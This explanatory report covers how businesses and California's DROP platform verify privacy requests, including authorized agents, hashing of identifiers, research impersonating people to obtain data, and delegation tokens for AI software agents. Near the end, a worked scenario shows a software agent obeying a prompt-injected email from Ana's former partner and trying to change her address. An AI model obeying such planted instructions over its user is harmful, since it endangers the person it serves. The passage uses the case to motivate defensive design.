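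The agency found that between July 1 and September 23, 2023, Honda made at least 119 consumers provide more information than necessary when they asked to opt out or limit the use of their sensitive data. Honda denied at least 20 such requests by insisting on verification. It also made at least 14 consumers confirm directly that they had authorized someone to act for them. Its form had a box for authorized agents to tick, but the reply went to the consumer's own email or postal address.

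The agency reasoned that identity checks protect people from impostors who want to see, delete or change their data. An impostor who sends an opt-out can do none of these things, so the potential harm is "minimal or nonexistent", while a check makes it harder for the consumer to opt out. The agency applied the same reasoning to authorized agents. A business may ask an agent for the consumer's signed permission, but it may not ask the consumer to confirm an opt-out, because section 7063 allows direct confirmation only for requests to access, correct or delete data.

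Honda agreed to pay $632,500. Of this, $382,500 was for its treatment of the 119, 20 and 14 consumers, or $2,500 for each of the 153 instances. The order also covered Honda's cookie controls, which required more clicks to refuse cookies than to accept them, and its missing contracts with advertising companies. Honda had to separate opt-outs from requests that need verification, stop asking consumers to confirm their authorized agents for opt-outs, and let authorized agents enter their own contact details.

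Because Honda settled, no court reviewed the agency's reasoning, and the company neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The order still shows that wrongful refusal can cost a business money, which gives businesses less reason to be suspicious of opt-outs, though the effect may be modest for a company of Honda's size. The order also lets businesses run stricter checks on access requests, where an impostor has much more to gain.

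A year later, the practice was still common. *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Schwartz and Brookman, 2026) reported an audit of 120 businesses subject to the law, in which 30 percent required verification for opt-outs. One large grocery chain made consumers verify their email address before they could make any privacy request.

### What happened when Consumer Reports sent requests

Consumer Reports tested the rules by acting as an authorized agent. Its three early studies covered different rights, so their results do not show a trend.

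| Period | Requests | Companies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 onward | 210 opt-outs, from a pool of 124 volunteers | 21 | 12 companies confirmed that they had stopped selling at least some data |
| Fall 2021 onward | 204 or 208 access requests for 104 volunteers | 21 | 51 fulfilled, 38 denied, 8 failed, 111 unknown |
| March to June 2022 | 1,666 opt-outs and deletion requests for 157 app users | 32 | 15 companies needed nothing more from the consumer or the authorized agent |

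In its opt-out study, Consumer Reports (2021) sent ten requests to each company. Each request included a letter, the consumer's signed permission and a certificate showing that Consumer Reports could do business in California. Twelve companies confirmed they had stopped some sales, five replied that they did not sell data, three did not confirm all the requests, and one wanted information that Consumer Reports had not collected.

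Badly designed websites caused much of the trouble. Acxiom, a data broker, asked senders whether they were acting for themselves, for someone under their guardianship or power of attorney, or for a dead relative. None of these options covered an authorized agent with signed permission, and a link to a special process eventually led back to the start. LiveRamp, another data company, responded to an opt-out request by opening an access request and inviting Consumer Reports to create an account. It also offered a one-time login, which did not work. Both companies fixed these problems after Consumer Reports pointed them out, which suggests carelessness at least as much as resistance.

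Access requests went worse. Consumer Reports' *Findings from helping 104 consumers access their own data from companies* counted 208 requests, two for each volunteer, while its *On Authorized Agents* gave the total as 204. On the larger count, companies are known to have fulfilled only about a quarter. The share would rise to 78 percent if they had also fulfilled every request with an unknown outcome, so the true success rate is unclear. In most of the unknown cases, the company did not tell the authorized agent what had happened. "Fulfilled" also included replies that the company held no data, and only about two dozen volunteers got meaningful access.

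Many denials followed identity checks that the volunteers could not complete. One information broker gave them 30 minutes after the authorized agent submitted the request, so a person at work could miss the deadline. A car company wanted vehicle identification numbers, purchase and sale dates and a driver's license. Some volunteers mistook genuine verification emails for scams, a problem that Consumer Reports' *A Dreamboat Authorized Agent Process* also describes. One company's form tried to verify the authorized agent as a person and asked for Consumer Reports' year of birth.

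A software agent that monitors Ana's inbox could easily meet a 30-minute deadline. This would help her get her data but also make the check less useful, because the broker sends the email to find out whether Ana wants the request, and the software would answer without asking her.

For 15 of the 104 volunteers, Consumer Reports obtained a power of attorney, which should have spared them these checks. At least two companies asked for checks anyway. A data broker asked one volunteer to verify her email address and take an "authentication exam", and a genealogy company asked two others for identity cards but seemed to back down when Consumer Reports reminded it of the rule. These cases are too few to give a refusal rate, but they resemble what the surveyed lawyers told the drafters of the uniform power-of-attorney law, which was that people may doubt an agent's authority even after receiving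 a document that should settle the question.

The companies also disagreed about who should receive the data. Some preferred to send it to the consumer, while an identity management business would send it only to the authorized agent. Consumer Reports had asked companies to send it directly to the consumer, and recommended that regulators let the consumer choose. Direct delivery is safer if the business uses an address it already had on file, because a dishonest operator would not receive the data.

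Consumer Reports' *An Early Look at How Companies Handle CCPA Requests* describes the third study, a trial of Permission Slip before its public release. Of the 32 companies, 15 handled requests without asking for anything more. Six never replied, six required the consumer to log in or prove her identity, three made the authorized agent fill in a web form, and two changed their procedure during the trial. The sample favored companies that accepted requests by email, and it included no access requests, so the trial probably made the process look easier than it was. Many web forms used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated submissions.

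Consumer Reports ran an authorized-agent service and campaigns for stronger privacy rules, so it is not a neutral observer. However, it warned the companies in advance in the first two studies, so they may have done better than they would have with an unknown operator. More recently, Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* (2026) reported that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfill requests. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) described a separate study in which data brokers made it difficult to submit requests.

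Bloomberg Government's *Companies Prefer California Opt-Out Guidance Instead of Rules* reports an industry group's complaint that authorized agents often fail to identify the consumer, name the right she is exercising or prove that she authorized them. The group wanted minimum standards for agents' requests. Consumer Reports wants businesses to copy authorized agents into correspondence and to identify the consumer in each message. These demands are compatible, and an operator could meet the industry group's fairly easily by including Ana's name, the right she is exercising and her signed permission in every request.

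California may yet write such standards. In March, *Reducing friction in the exercise of privacy rights* (2026) invited comments on whether the regulations need to change. It was published by CalPrivacy, the newer name of the state's privacy agency, and mentioned identity checks and dealings with authorized agents among the difficulties businesses might face.

### The Data Rights Protocol

After the opt-out study, Fahs and Mahoney argued in *Authorized Agents* that requests would not work at scale while every company had its own procedure. Consumer Reports and 11 other organizations launched the Data Rights Protocol in October 2021 to replace these procedures with one technical standard. An authorized agent's system sends a structured request, instead of an email or a form, to the business or to a contractor that handles its privacy requests, and the recipient's system can process it automatically.

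A common format solves some of the problems in the studies. It can have separate fields for the consumer and the authorized agent, so nobody has to guess whose name to enter. Verifying the consumer's identity is harder. Consumer Reports proposed building on OAuth2 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with" buttons, so that the authorized agent could check who the consumer was and pass on only the details each business needed. It argued that this could shift the whole burden and liability of verification to authorized agents.

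Having the operator check Ana's identity would save her from repeating the same check for hundreds of data brokers, but each business would then depend on a check it had not performed. If an operator mistook Ana's former partner for Ana, all of those businesses could act on the same mistake. This would do little harm for opt-outs, but for access requests a business would still need a way to decide which operators to trust, and might also need to message Ana separately.

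Consumer Reports released the first full version of the Data Rights Protocol on January 28, 2025 (*Announcing Data Rights Protocol v1.0*). By then, Permission Slip, OneTrust, Transcend and Yorba had implemented it. Later that year, Consumer Reports and OneTrust tested it in working systems. Permission Slip sent requests, and OneTrust's software processed them for Consumer Reports' own privacy program. The test showed that the technology worked from end to end, but because Consumer Reports was both sender and recipient, it did not show that an unconnected business would accept such requests. At the time, the consortium was still finalizing the governance agreement it needed for wider adoption.

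According to Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip's Next Chapter with DeleteMe*, the organization announced in May 2026 that it was transferring the Permission Slip app, which had processed nearly 5 million requests, to DeleteMe, a company that removes people's data from the internet. Consumer Reports expected DeleteMe to take over fully by July. People who had chosen a nonprofit to act for them would then have a company acting for them instead, and a business with an old signed permission on file might reasonably ask whether it covered the new operator. Section 7063 does not deal with such transfers.

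### Stealing data with an access request

Some identity checks are needed despite the obstacles described in these studies, and some businesses have checked too little. The best-known demonstration comes from Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right of access similar to California's since 2018. In 2019, the security researcher James Pavur tested whether he could use this right to steal the identity of his fiancée, Casey Knerr, who had agreed to the experiment and co-wrote the paper, *GDPArrrrr*.

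Pavur wrote to 150 organizations in Knerr's name. For the first 75 letters, he used only basic information such as her name, email addresses and phone numbers. He then used details from the replies to make the next 75 more convincing. Of the 83 organizations that held data about her, 24 percent disclosed it without verifying who was asking. Another 16 percent asked for easily forged identification, and 39 percent asked for stronger proof. About 3 percent misunderstood the request and deleted her data. The material he obtained included her Social Security number.

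The experiment involved only one target, and Pavur did not forge documents, so the percentages do not predict how often a real thief would succeed. The two rounds of letters are more informative, because careless replies to the first gave him facts he could use to satisfy more careful organizations in the second. California's suggestion of matching three details is vulnerable to the same method, because a business cannot tell whether the sender knows Ana's old address from living there or from another company's reply. The perjury declaration adds a legal threat, but it may not deter someone already prepared to impersonate her.

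In 2019, Mariano Di Martino and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they used publicly available information to impersonate people in requests to 55 organizations. Fifteen disclosed personal data. The researchers told organizations about the flaws and retested 40 of them two years later. Among those 40, 53 percent of the previously vulnerable organizations had not fixed the problem, and 27 percent of those that had passed the first test now appeared to have weaker policies. None of these experiments measures how often criminals use the method.

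A business could ask everyone for a passport, but this would shut out people who don't have one and create a new collection of sensitive files for thieves to steal. A more useful check would be to contact the person through a channel the business had on file before the request arrived. Pavur could supply facts about Knerr, but he could not have answered a call to her phone. If the person had changed her number, the business would need another way to verify her identity, or the check would lock her out too.

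### Requests through third parties in Europe and the UK

The GDPR has no equivalent of California's authorized agent. It lets people authorize certain nonprofit bodies to bring complaints and legal claims for them, but it has no special procedure for making access requests through a third party. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepts in its guidelines on the right of access that someone else may make the request. That person's authority depends on national law on representation, including powers of attorney, and the organization should check both that authority and the identity of the person whose data is requested.

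Europe also does not exempt particular kinds of request from identity checks. An organization that has "reasonable doubts" about who sent a request may ask for more information, both when the request is for a copy of personal data and when it is to stop using the data for direct marketing. The organization should weigh the risk in each case, which should lead to something close to California's treatment of opt-outs. But a European company that asked for too much could argue that its doubts were reasonable, whereas Honda broke a specific rule.

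The Board's guidelines also cover companies that run portals for sending access requests. An organization must deal with such a request if the portal is acting legitimately for the person, but it can send the data to the person by another route if, for example, it has concerns about the portal's security. This gives the organization more control than California's rules do. It protects Ana from a careless operator, but it also makes the operator less useful to her.

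The UK kept the GDPR's basic structure after leaving the European Union, and its Information Commissioner's Office has also addressed portals in detail. The third party must supply evidence of its authority, such as a written authorization or a power of attorney. The organization should consider whether it can verify the person's identity and whether she authorized the portal. It does not have to pay a fee or sign up to a service to read the request. Without proof of authority, the organization does not have to comply. But if it can reach the person, it should ask her whether she wants to make a request.

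Privacy laws differ on whether time spent checking identity counts toward the response deadline, which affects businesses' incentives. A California business has 45 days to answer an access request, including time spent verifying the sender, although it can extend the period. In the UK, the one-month period does not start until the organization receives the identification it reasonably needs. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a necessary identity check can suspend the period if the organization asks promptly. Pausing the deadline gives staff time to avoid an irreversible disclosure, but it also lets an organization delay an unwelcome request by asking for another document. Consumer Reports proposed a compromise for California that would give consumers at least five business days to complete a check, without counting those days toward the business's 45.

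## What changes when the state runs one channel for deletion requests?

The deletion right in California's general privacy law covers only data that a business collected from the consumer herself, but data brokers mostly sell data they got elsewhere. The Delete Act, signed in October 2023, fills this gap. CalPrivacy's *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the Act lets a consumer send a single verifiable request to every registered data broker. The agency built the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to carry these requests. DROP opened to consumers in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on August 1.

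DROP moves the job of verifying requests from the institution that receives them to the state. A broker that gets Ana's request through DROP is not allowed to contact her to verify it.

### How a request travels

Under the rules in the Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), CalPrivacy first verifies that Ana lives in California. If it cannot, she may not submit a request, though she has ten calendar days to ask for a review. The agency rejected a commenter's suggestion to infer residency from a person's internet address, because people can easily disguise where they are connecting from. It planned to use a state identity service that offers several ways to prove residency.

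Ana then enters the identifiers that brokers may have filed her data under: her name, birth date and ZIP code (the US postcode), email addresses, phone numbers, and perhaps her phone's advertising ID. The agency planned to confirm that she controls each email address and phone number, for example by sending a code.

CalPrivacy sorts the identifiers into lists, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and hashes every entry to disguise it. At least once every 45 calendar days, each broker must download the lists that correspond to the data it holds. The broker compares them with its own records and has 45 days from the download to delete what it finds, including any inferences it has drawn about Ana. It must also tell its contractors to delete her data.

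The request stays in effect after that. A broker that finds no match must save the list and check newly collected records against it before selling them, so Ana's software agent doesn't need to file again every few months, as it might with ordinary letters.

At its next session, the broker reports one of four results for each request.

| Result | What happened | What the broker may still hold |
|---|---|---|
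| Record deleted | The identifier matched Ana's record | Exempt data, data she gave the broker directly, and enough to recognize her in future |
| Record opted out of sale | The identifier matched several people | Data about all of them, which it may no longer sell or share |
| Record exempted | The identifier matched, but the law exempts all the data | All of it |
| Record not found | Nothing matched | Any record filed under an identifier that Ana did not enter, or entered differently |

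Ana can look up the results with an ID that DROP gives her. An answer can take about 90 days, because a broker may wait 45 days to download her request and another 45 to report on it.

### Why a single character defeats a match

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but calculating the text from the hash is impractical. CalPrivacy and a broker can therefore compare hashes to find people who appear in both their records, without CalPrivacy sending the broker a readable list of names.

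This works only if both sides write the name the same way, so the rules tell brokers how to standardize a copy of their records. Suppose Ana's full name is Ana Núñez-Ortiz.

| Field | Broker's record | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Ana | ana |
| Last name | Núñez-Ortiz | nunezortiz |
| Birth date | March 7, 1988 | 19880307 |
| ZIP code | 95814-2203 | 95814 |

The broker hashes each standardized field separately, joins the four hashes without spaces, and hashes the result. If H is the hash function and + means joining two strings, the broker calculates:

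H( H(ana) + H(nunezortiz) + H(19880307) + H(95814) )

If Ana's entry in DROP has the same four values, CalPrivacy's string matches the broker's and the broker has found her. But if the broker's record has her as "Anna", the match fails, because similar texts do not have similar hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. H(anna) is likewise nothing like H(ana), so the final strings differ too. The broker reports that it found no record, and it can't tell that the other three fields agreed.

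Standardizing removes differences in capitals, accents and punctuation, but it doesn't correct a misspelling, a former surname or an old ZIP code. DROP is therefore more likely to miss people who have moved or changed their names, though the email and phone lists may still match them.

Hashing also does little to hide phone numbers, because a US number has only ten digits and a broker could hash every possible number and match the results against the list. In CalPrivacy's *FSOR Appendix A*, which contains the agency's replies to public comments, some commenters warned that brokers might use the hashed lists to add to their databases. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would reveal only the entries both sides already had. The agency replied that brokers must keep the lists to recognize people in data they collect later, and that it could take action against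 any broker that misused them.

### From a partial match to an exact one

Under CalPrivacy's first draft, published in April 2025, when a list combined several identifiers, a broker had to act if more than 50 percent of them matched. Three matching fields out of four were enough, so the broker would have found Ana's record under "Anna".

The original threshold would also have matched Ana's cousin, who has the same name and ZIP code but a different birth date. If the broker had records on both women, it would have had to stop selling data about both. If it had only the cousin's record, it would have deleted her data even though she had not asked it to. After many commenters objected, the agency raised the threshold to 100 percent. That makes brokers less likely to act on the wrong person's data but more likely to refuse a valid request, because a typing error can let a broker keep Ana's record.

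The change is slightly at odds with the agency's view that people have less at stake in data they never gave to a broker. If a mistaken deletion does little harm, a looser match should be acceptable. A better reason to require an exact match is that the cousin would probably never learn of a mistaken deletion, while Ana can see that a broker found no record and add another identifier.

According to CalPrivacy's *FSOR Appendix B*, which covers the second round of comments, one commenter thought that even exact matching would delete too much, because a list may contain only one identifier. Others gave the example of an office's main phone number. CalPrivacy answered that a person must control a number to enter it, and that a number shared by several people leads only to an opt-out. This answer works for the office phone but less well for a reassigned number. If a broker's file still links Ana's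 new number to its previous owner, an exact match could delete the previous owner's record.

### Authorized agents and the brokers' objection

Section 7621 lets an authorized agent "aid in a consumer's deletion request", but only "after the consumer has their residency verified". Ana or her operator must enter the operator's name and email address in her DROP account before submitting the request. The operator may not cancel the request unless she expressly tells it to. Nobody has to produce the signed permission that an ordinary business could demand before deleting her data.

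Supporters of authorized agents wanted a separate portal where an agent could file for many people, because sharing login details is risky for consumers. CalPrivacy said DROP was not designed to host one, so an operator must work through each customer's own account.

Data brokers objected that these rules permit unauthorized deletions, because brokers can neither ask for proof of an agent's authority nor check with the consumer. One commenter warned that anybody could claim to be an agent and submit the whole telephone directory. Others said a company could wipe out a competitor's database, or an activist could remove voters whose opinions he disliked. Brokers wanted the same checks that the general privacy law allows, and protection from lawsuits over deletions that turned out to be unauthorized.

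CalPrivacy replied that the Delete Act requires a verifiable request but does not require brokers to verify it. Having hundreds of brokers repeat the check would defeat the purpose of a single request. Ana would also know about the request, because she must pass the residency check before an agent can help her. The agency said it had no power to protect brokers from lawsuits by others, though it would consider their compliance with the rules when deciding whether to take action itself. When brokers raised the objection again in the second round, the agency gave no substantive answer, treating it as outside the changes then open for comment.

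The telephone directory example is far-fetched because every person listed would have to pass the residency check. But the check establishes only that Ana is a Californian, not that she asked this operator to file. A software agent that controls her browser and email might be able to complete some of the steps without her. A confirmation message to her phone would help. The Social Security Administration similarly notifies a claimant when it records a representative. CalPrivacy rejected a proposal for automatic confirmation emails because people can look up the status of their requests, but someone who does not know about a request has no reason to look it up.

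The agency's argument about harm is only partly convincing, because a person can depend on data that she never supplied. One commenter wanted DROP to warn people that deletion might leave them out of data used to decide eligibility. When another asked for a way to reverse mistaken deletions, CalPrivacy answered that consumers can cancel a request at any time. But under the final rules, they must wait 45 days to cancel. By then a broker may have deleted the data, and canceling does not restore it. Still, the broker may be able to buy the data again, and an impostor who files a deletion request learns nothing about Ana, so a lighter check than for an access request seems justified.

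The agency also relied on the fact that the two deletion rights cover different data, but that difference is about to shrink. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a law, signed in September, that extends the ordinary right to data a business got from third parties. From January 1, 2027, a business that receives a deletion request directly will check the sender's identity before deleting the kind of data that brokers delete through DROP without checking identity themselves.

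### Use and first results

About 242,000 people had used DROP by February 2026. Rosemblat and Andrusov (2026), in *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, counted more than 345,000 requests by July 15, containing over 1.3 million identifiers, or almost four per request. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported that more than 500,000 people had used it by late August and more than 600,000 by November 24.

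By then, each user had obtained more than 200 deletions on average. More than 600 brokers were active in DROP in July, so roughly a third of them had deleted something for the typical user. The others may still have complied, since many may have had no record of that user or held only exempt data.

Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on a privacy company's blog, quotes CalPrivacy's October announcement that at least one broker had deleted data for 99.9 percent of users. Brokers had reported deleting nearly 100 million profiles. Tobin points out that these figures come from the brokers' own reports. A broker that standardized its records carelessly could honestly report finding nobody, and Ana could not tell. The Delete Act requires independent audits, which may eventually show how accurate the reports are.

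A shared channel can handle a volume of requests that would overwhelm people reading letters. If 600,000 users each send a request to 600 brokers, the total is 360 million requests, and software can process nearly all of them. Consumers pay nothing. Brokers partly fund the system through a registration fee, set at $6,000 each for 2026.

### The Global Privacy Control

DROP does not cover the online shop that sells data it collected from Ana directly. California has a simpler mechanism for that case, the Global Privacy Control, which is a signal a browser sends to each website it visits to opt the visitor out of the sale or sharing of their data. The signal does not include the visitor's name, and the site does not check who sent it.

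Section 7025 of the privacy regulations, which CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) would amend, makes the signal a legally valid opt-out. A business that sells or shares personal data must apply the opt-out to the browser or device, to any profile linked to them, and to the consumer herself if it knows who she is. The business may ask her to identify herself so that it can also stop offline sales, but it must honor the signal even if she doesn't respond. The signal's provider must make clear that using it is meant to opt her out, which gives some assurance that she wants this result.

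CalPrivacy enforces the duty to honor opt-out signals and lists settlements with Tractor Supply in September 2025 and PlayOn Sports in February 2026 over failures to do so. From January 1, 2027, the state's Opt Me Out Act requires browser developers to offer a setting that sends the signal. On December 4, 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened formal public comment on new rules for such signals.

The lack of an identity check creates a small problem for software agents. If Ana's agent visits the shop using a browser on its operator's server, the signal applies to that browser, not to the phone she shops on. The agent would have to log in to her account for the shop to connect the opt-out with her.

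### Which rights suit a central channel

DROP works because every request is for the same thing, software can check whether a record matches, and the response is a short status that reveals little about Ana. Opt-outs meet these conditions at least as well as deletions do, and a central channel could send them to businesses whose websites she never visits.

Deletion is harder to centralize for businesses that Ana uses. She might want one shop to erase her purchases and another to keep her receipts, and a mistake could destroy family photographs. A channel could still carry these requests if she chose the businesses one by one and if deletions that could do more harm were checked more carefully.

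Access requests would need far more protection than deletion requests. James Pavur had to write to each company separately, whereas an impostor who passed the state's one check could collect files from hundreds of companies. The state would need to verify Ana's identity as well as where she lived, and companies would have to send the data to an address that an impostor could not change.

Her complaint to the credit bureau and her benefit appeal depend on disputed facts. A shared portal could confirm her identity and deliver her documents, but no list can show whether a debt is hers or whether an agency calculated her income correctly. The appeal also goes to only one body, so she would gain little from a portal that reaches hundreds.

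A single wrongful refusal can also do more damage when requests go through a central channel. If one business rejects Ana's proof of identity, she can still approach the others, but if DROP wrongly decides that she is not a Californian, she loses access to every broker at once. One commenter asked for a way to send deletion requests outside DROP, and CalPrivacy did not substantively answer. The wider deletion right that takes effect in 2027 should provide such a way, although Ana would have to contact each broker separately and pass its identity check.

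## How can a software agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

DROP's residency check does not show whether Ana asked a particular software agent to file her deletion request. A shop or benefits agency that receives a filing directly knows even less, and it may want proof of four separate facts:

1. A real person is behind the filing.
2. That person is Ana.
3. Ana authorized this software agent to act for her.
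4. This act is within her mandate.

A solved CAPTCHA suggests that a human is present but doesn't identify them. A passport scan may show that the person is Ana, but not that she authorized any software. Even if she authorized software to request a copy of her data, she may not have agreed to have the copy sent to a new address.

The shop needs almost none of this proof to honor an opt-out, but it has reason to want all of it before disclosing her file. Proof that a real person exists matters most to institutions worried about the volume of complaints, since an operator could otherwise invent six hundred complainants.

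### How a digital signature works

Suppose Ana's phone creates two keys, a private key that never leaves the phone and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a permission, the phone hashes the text, as brokers hash names for DROP, and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature.

Toy numbers show how this works in RSA, a widely used signature method. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash of Ana's permission is 4, the phone raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The shop raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash.

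4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + **16**

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + **4**

If somebody alters the permission so that its hash is 5, the shop's calculation still gives 4, so the check fails. An impostor could work out this private key because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

The check shows that whoever controls the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the key is Ana's. Someone the shop trusts must vouch for that, much as a notary does for a signature on paper.

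### How an access token works

An access token is a digital record that lets a program do limited things with someone's account. Services usually issue these tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard that can let an online calendar read a traveler's itinerary from an airline without learning her airline password.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how software agents can use it. The software agent sends Ana's browser to an authorization server, a system that the institution trusts to handle permissions. She logs in and approves the access there, so the software agent never sees her password. The server gives the software agent a one-time code, which it exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity. The token identifies Ana, the software agent, the institution that should accept it and the access she approved.

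The language model inside the software agent should not have access to the token either. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text in an email or web page to make a model follow a stranger's instructions. Kasselman and colleagues therefore want the surrounding program to hold all tokens and keys, so that the model has none to reveal.

### Why a shared password proves so little

Ana could skip all this and give the software her password. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes similar shortcuts. A software agent can take over a browser where the user is already logged in, or reuse the cookies that keep her logged in. In each case, the software looks to the shop like Ana at her keyboard.

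The password therefore gives the shop no evidence that she authorized this software. Her former partner might know it too, and his login would look the same. The password also doesn't show the limits of her mandate, because whoever logs in can do anything she can, including changing her address and closing her account. To withdraw her permission, she has to change the password.

| What the shop receives | Is there a real person? | Is it Ana? | Did she authorize this software? | Is this act within her mandate? |
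|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHA | Weak evidence, since software can solve many | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Ana's password | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Official digital identity, shown from her phone | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Access token | Depends on the login behind it | Depends on the login | Good evidence | Only if the institution offers narrow permissions |
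| Delegation token | Depends on the login | Depends on the login | Good evidence | Good evidence, if the limits are precise |

### The three tokens

A delegation token is a signed digital record of which software agent may do what for whom, and until when. South and colleagues proposed it in January 2025 as one of three tokens in a framework that extends OAuth 2.0 and its companion login standard, OpenID Connect.

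People already use the **user's ID token** when they log in to one website with an account from another. The company that runs the login service, known as an OpenID Provider, signs the token to vouch for the user. If the company knows Ana only by an email address, the token proves only that someone controls that address. A provider that has checked her passport can vouch for her identity.

The **agent-ID token** identifies the software agent. It can contain only a unique identifier, or also describe what the software can and cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of a physician whose text-only software agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal sends the agent a video assessment that it cannot process, and the agent makes a diagnosis without it. If a token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. A benefits agency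 could similarly use the token to avoid sending scanned evidence to software that cannot read it. If the token includes the software's version, the agency could also notice when an operator has replaced the model since Ana gave her permission.

The **delegation token** connects the other two. It contains a hash of each, so nobody can attach Ana's permission to a different person or different software. It also lists the permitted acts, gives an expiry date or a place to check for revocation, and can include an address for logging what the software does.

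Ana logs in to the OpenID Provider, registers her software agent there and issues the delegation token. The operator could register the agent automatically when she opens an account. A receiving institution can then verify the tokens with the provider.

In the proposal, the user signs the delegation token, but ordinary login buttons do not give her a key to sign with. With today's systems, an operator would probably have the login provider sign after Ana clicks "approve", so the shop would be relying on the provider's record of that click. South and colleagues also suggest that AI companies could act as OpenID Providers. This would be convenient, but the company running the software would then be vouching for its own permission to act, so for an access request the shop would be wise to ask for a signature from someone else.

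### Turning ordinary instructions into limits

Ana will probably tell her software agent something like "get me a copy of everything the shop has on me, but don't change anything". A model can usually follow this, but South and colleagues consider such instructions too unreliable to limit what an agent may do. Words such as "sensitive" are ambiguous, and a prompt injection can override what the user said.

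The proposed translation has three steps. Ana writes her instruction, a language model turns it into structured rules, and she reviews and corrects the rules before they take effect. Her rules might allow the software agent to submit an access request and ask about its progress, forbid it from changing her contact details, and require her approval for anything else. Ordinary software enforces the rules, so forbidden acts are still blocked if someone later tricks the model.

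South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and databases, from limits on tasks. They want to base enforcement on resources because a computer can list resources and decide about each one. This approach suits the access request fairly well but suits the benefit appeal badly, because the risk in the appeal comes from what the software writes. A rule can let the software agent submit a statement to the agency, but it cannot easily stop the agent from conceding in that statement that Ana was overpaid.

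The translation can also go wrong. Ana may overlook a mistake, especially if there are many rules, and rules that were right in March may not fit a new situation in June. South and colleagues left the question of how reliably models can do the translation to later work.

Asking Ana about every doubtful act also isn't enough, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on advice from the US standards institute NIST, recommends reserving human approval for rare steps with serious consequences. For filings, these would be the same acts that a power of attorney should have to authorize expressly, such as withdrawing an appeal.

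### Ana's access request

South and colleagues do not prescribe the exact contents of a delegation token. One for Ana's access request might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Token number | 0192-7F3A |
| Principal | Hash of Ana's ID token, which contains her name and verified email address |
| Software agent | Hash of the agent-ID token, which contains the operator's name, the software version and its public key |
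| Recipient | The online shop only |
| Allowed acts | Submit one access request; ask about its progress |
| Delivery | Only to the postal address on file on December 1, 2026 |
| Forbidden acts | Change contact details; delete data; close the account; pass this authority on |
| Valid | December 7, 2026, to January 31, 2027 |
| Revocation | Where to check whether Ana has withdrawn her permission |
| Signature | Made with Ana's private key |

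The software agent files the request on December 7. Under California's 45-day limit, the shop's reply is due by January 21, and the token leaves ten more days for follow-up. The shop's system makes five checks:

1. It verifies the signature with Ana's public key, after the provider confirms that the key is hers.
2. It confirms that the token is meant for this shop, has not expired and is still in force.
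3. It verifies the ID token and matches the name and email address to her account.
4. It sends the software agent a random number to sign with its own private key. A thief who had copied the tokens without the key would fail here.
5. It looks for the requested act on the list of allowed acts and finds it.

The shop accepts the request. A week later, the software agent reads an email from Ana's former partner, who poses as the shop and tells it to update her delivery address "to avoid delays". The software agent follows the instruction and sends the shop the former partner's address. The signature, dates and identities pass the shop's checks as before, but a change of address is on the list of forbidden acts, so the shop's system rejects it and alerts Ana. If the software agent had been using her password, the change would probably have gone through.

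If Ana really had moved, she would need a way to approve the change. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a draft standard for such cases. The institution refuses the request and returns a signed description of the act that needs approval. The software agent passes this description to an authorization server, which asks Ana directly. If she agrees, the server issues a token for exactly that act. The agent cannot reword the description without invalidating the institution's signature. If the agent instead asks for her approval in its own chat window, the institution cannot verify that she gave it. Kasselman and colleagues also do not accept such a confirmation as sufficient authorization.

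None of this helps if her former partner can log in to her account with the provider. He could then issue a valid delegation token to his own software agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that such logins use a passkey, a key stored on the user's device that a fake website cannot trick the user into giving away. A passkey would stop someone who knows only her password, though perhaps not someone who can also unlock her phone.

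The token also has some legal value. South and colleagues compare their framework to the security procedures in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, which can help prove whose act a record was. The token could plausibly also serve as the signed permission that a California business may request from an authorized agent. Because the limits on the agent's authority are written into the token, the shop, unlike the singers in *Kidd v. Edison*, could not claim to be unaware of them.

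### Expiry and revocation

Unlike a paper power of attorney, a token can direct the institution to an up-to-date record of whether the principal has revoked it. It can also have an expiry date.

Security engineers prefer tokens that expire quickly, because a stolen one soon becomes useless, but legal filings can take months. As a compromise, the provider can record Ana's permission for eight weeks, while the software agent collects a new access token, valid for a few minutes, each time it contacts the shop. If Ana withdraws her permission, the provider issues no more tokens.

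An institution can also be warned as soon as something changes. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, published in 2025, defines messages that one system can send another when, for example, someone revokes a session or changes a credential. Kasselman and colleagues would require institutions to stop using a token after receiving such a message. But revoking access cannot reinstate an appeal that has already been withdrawn or bring back a file that has already been mailed.

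### What works now and what is still a draft

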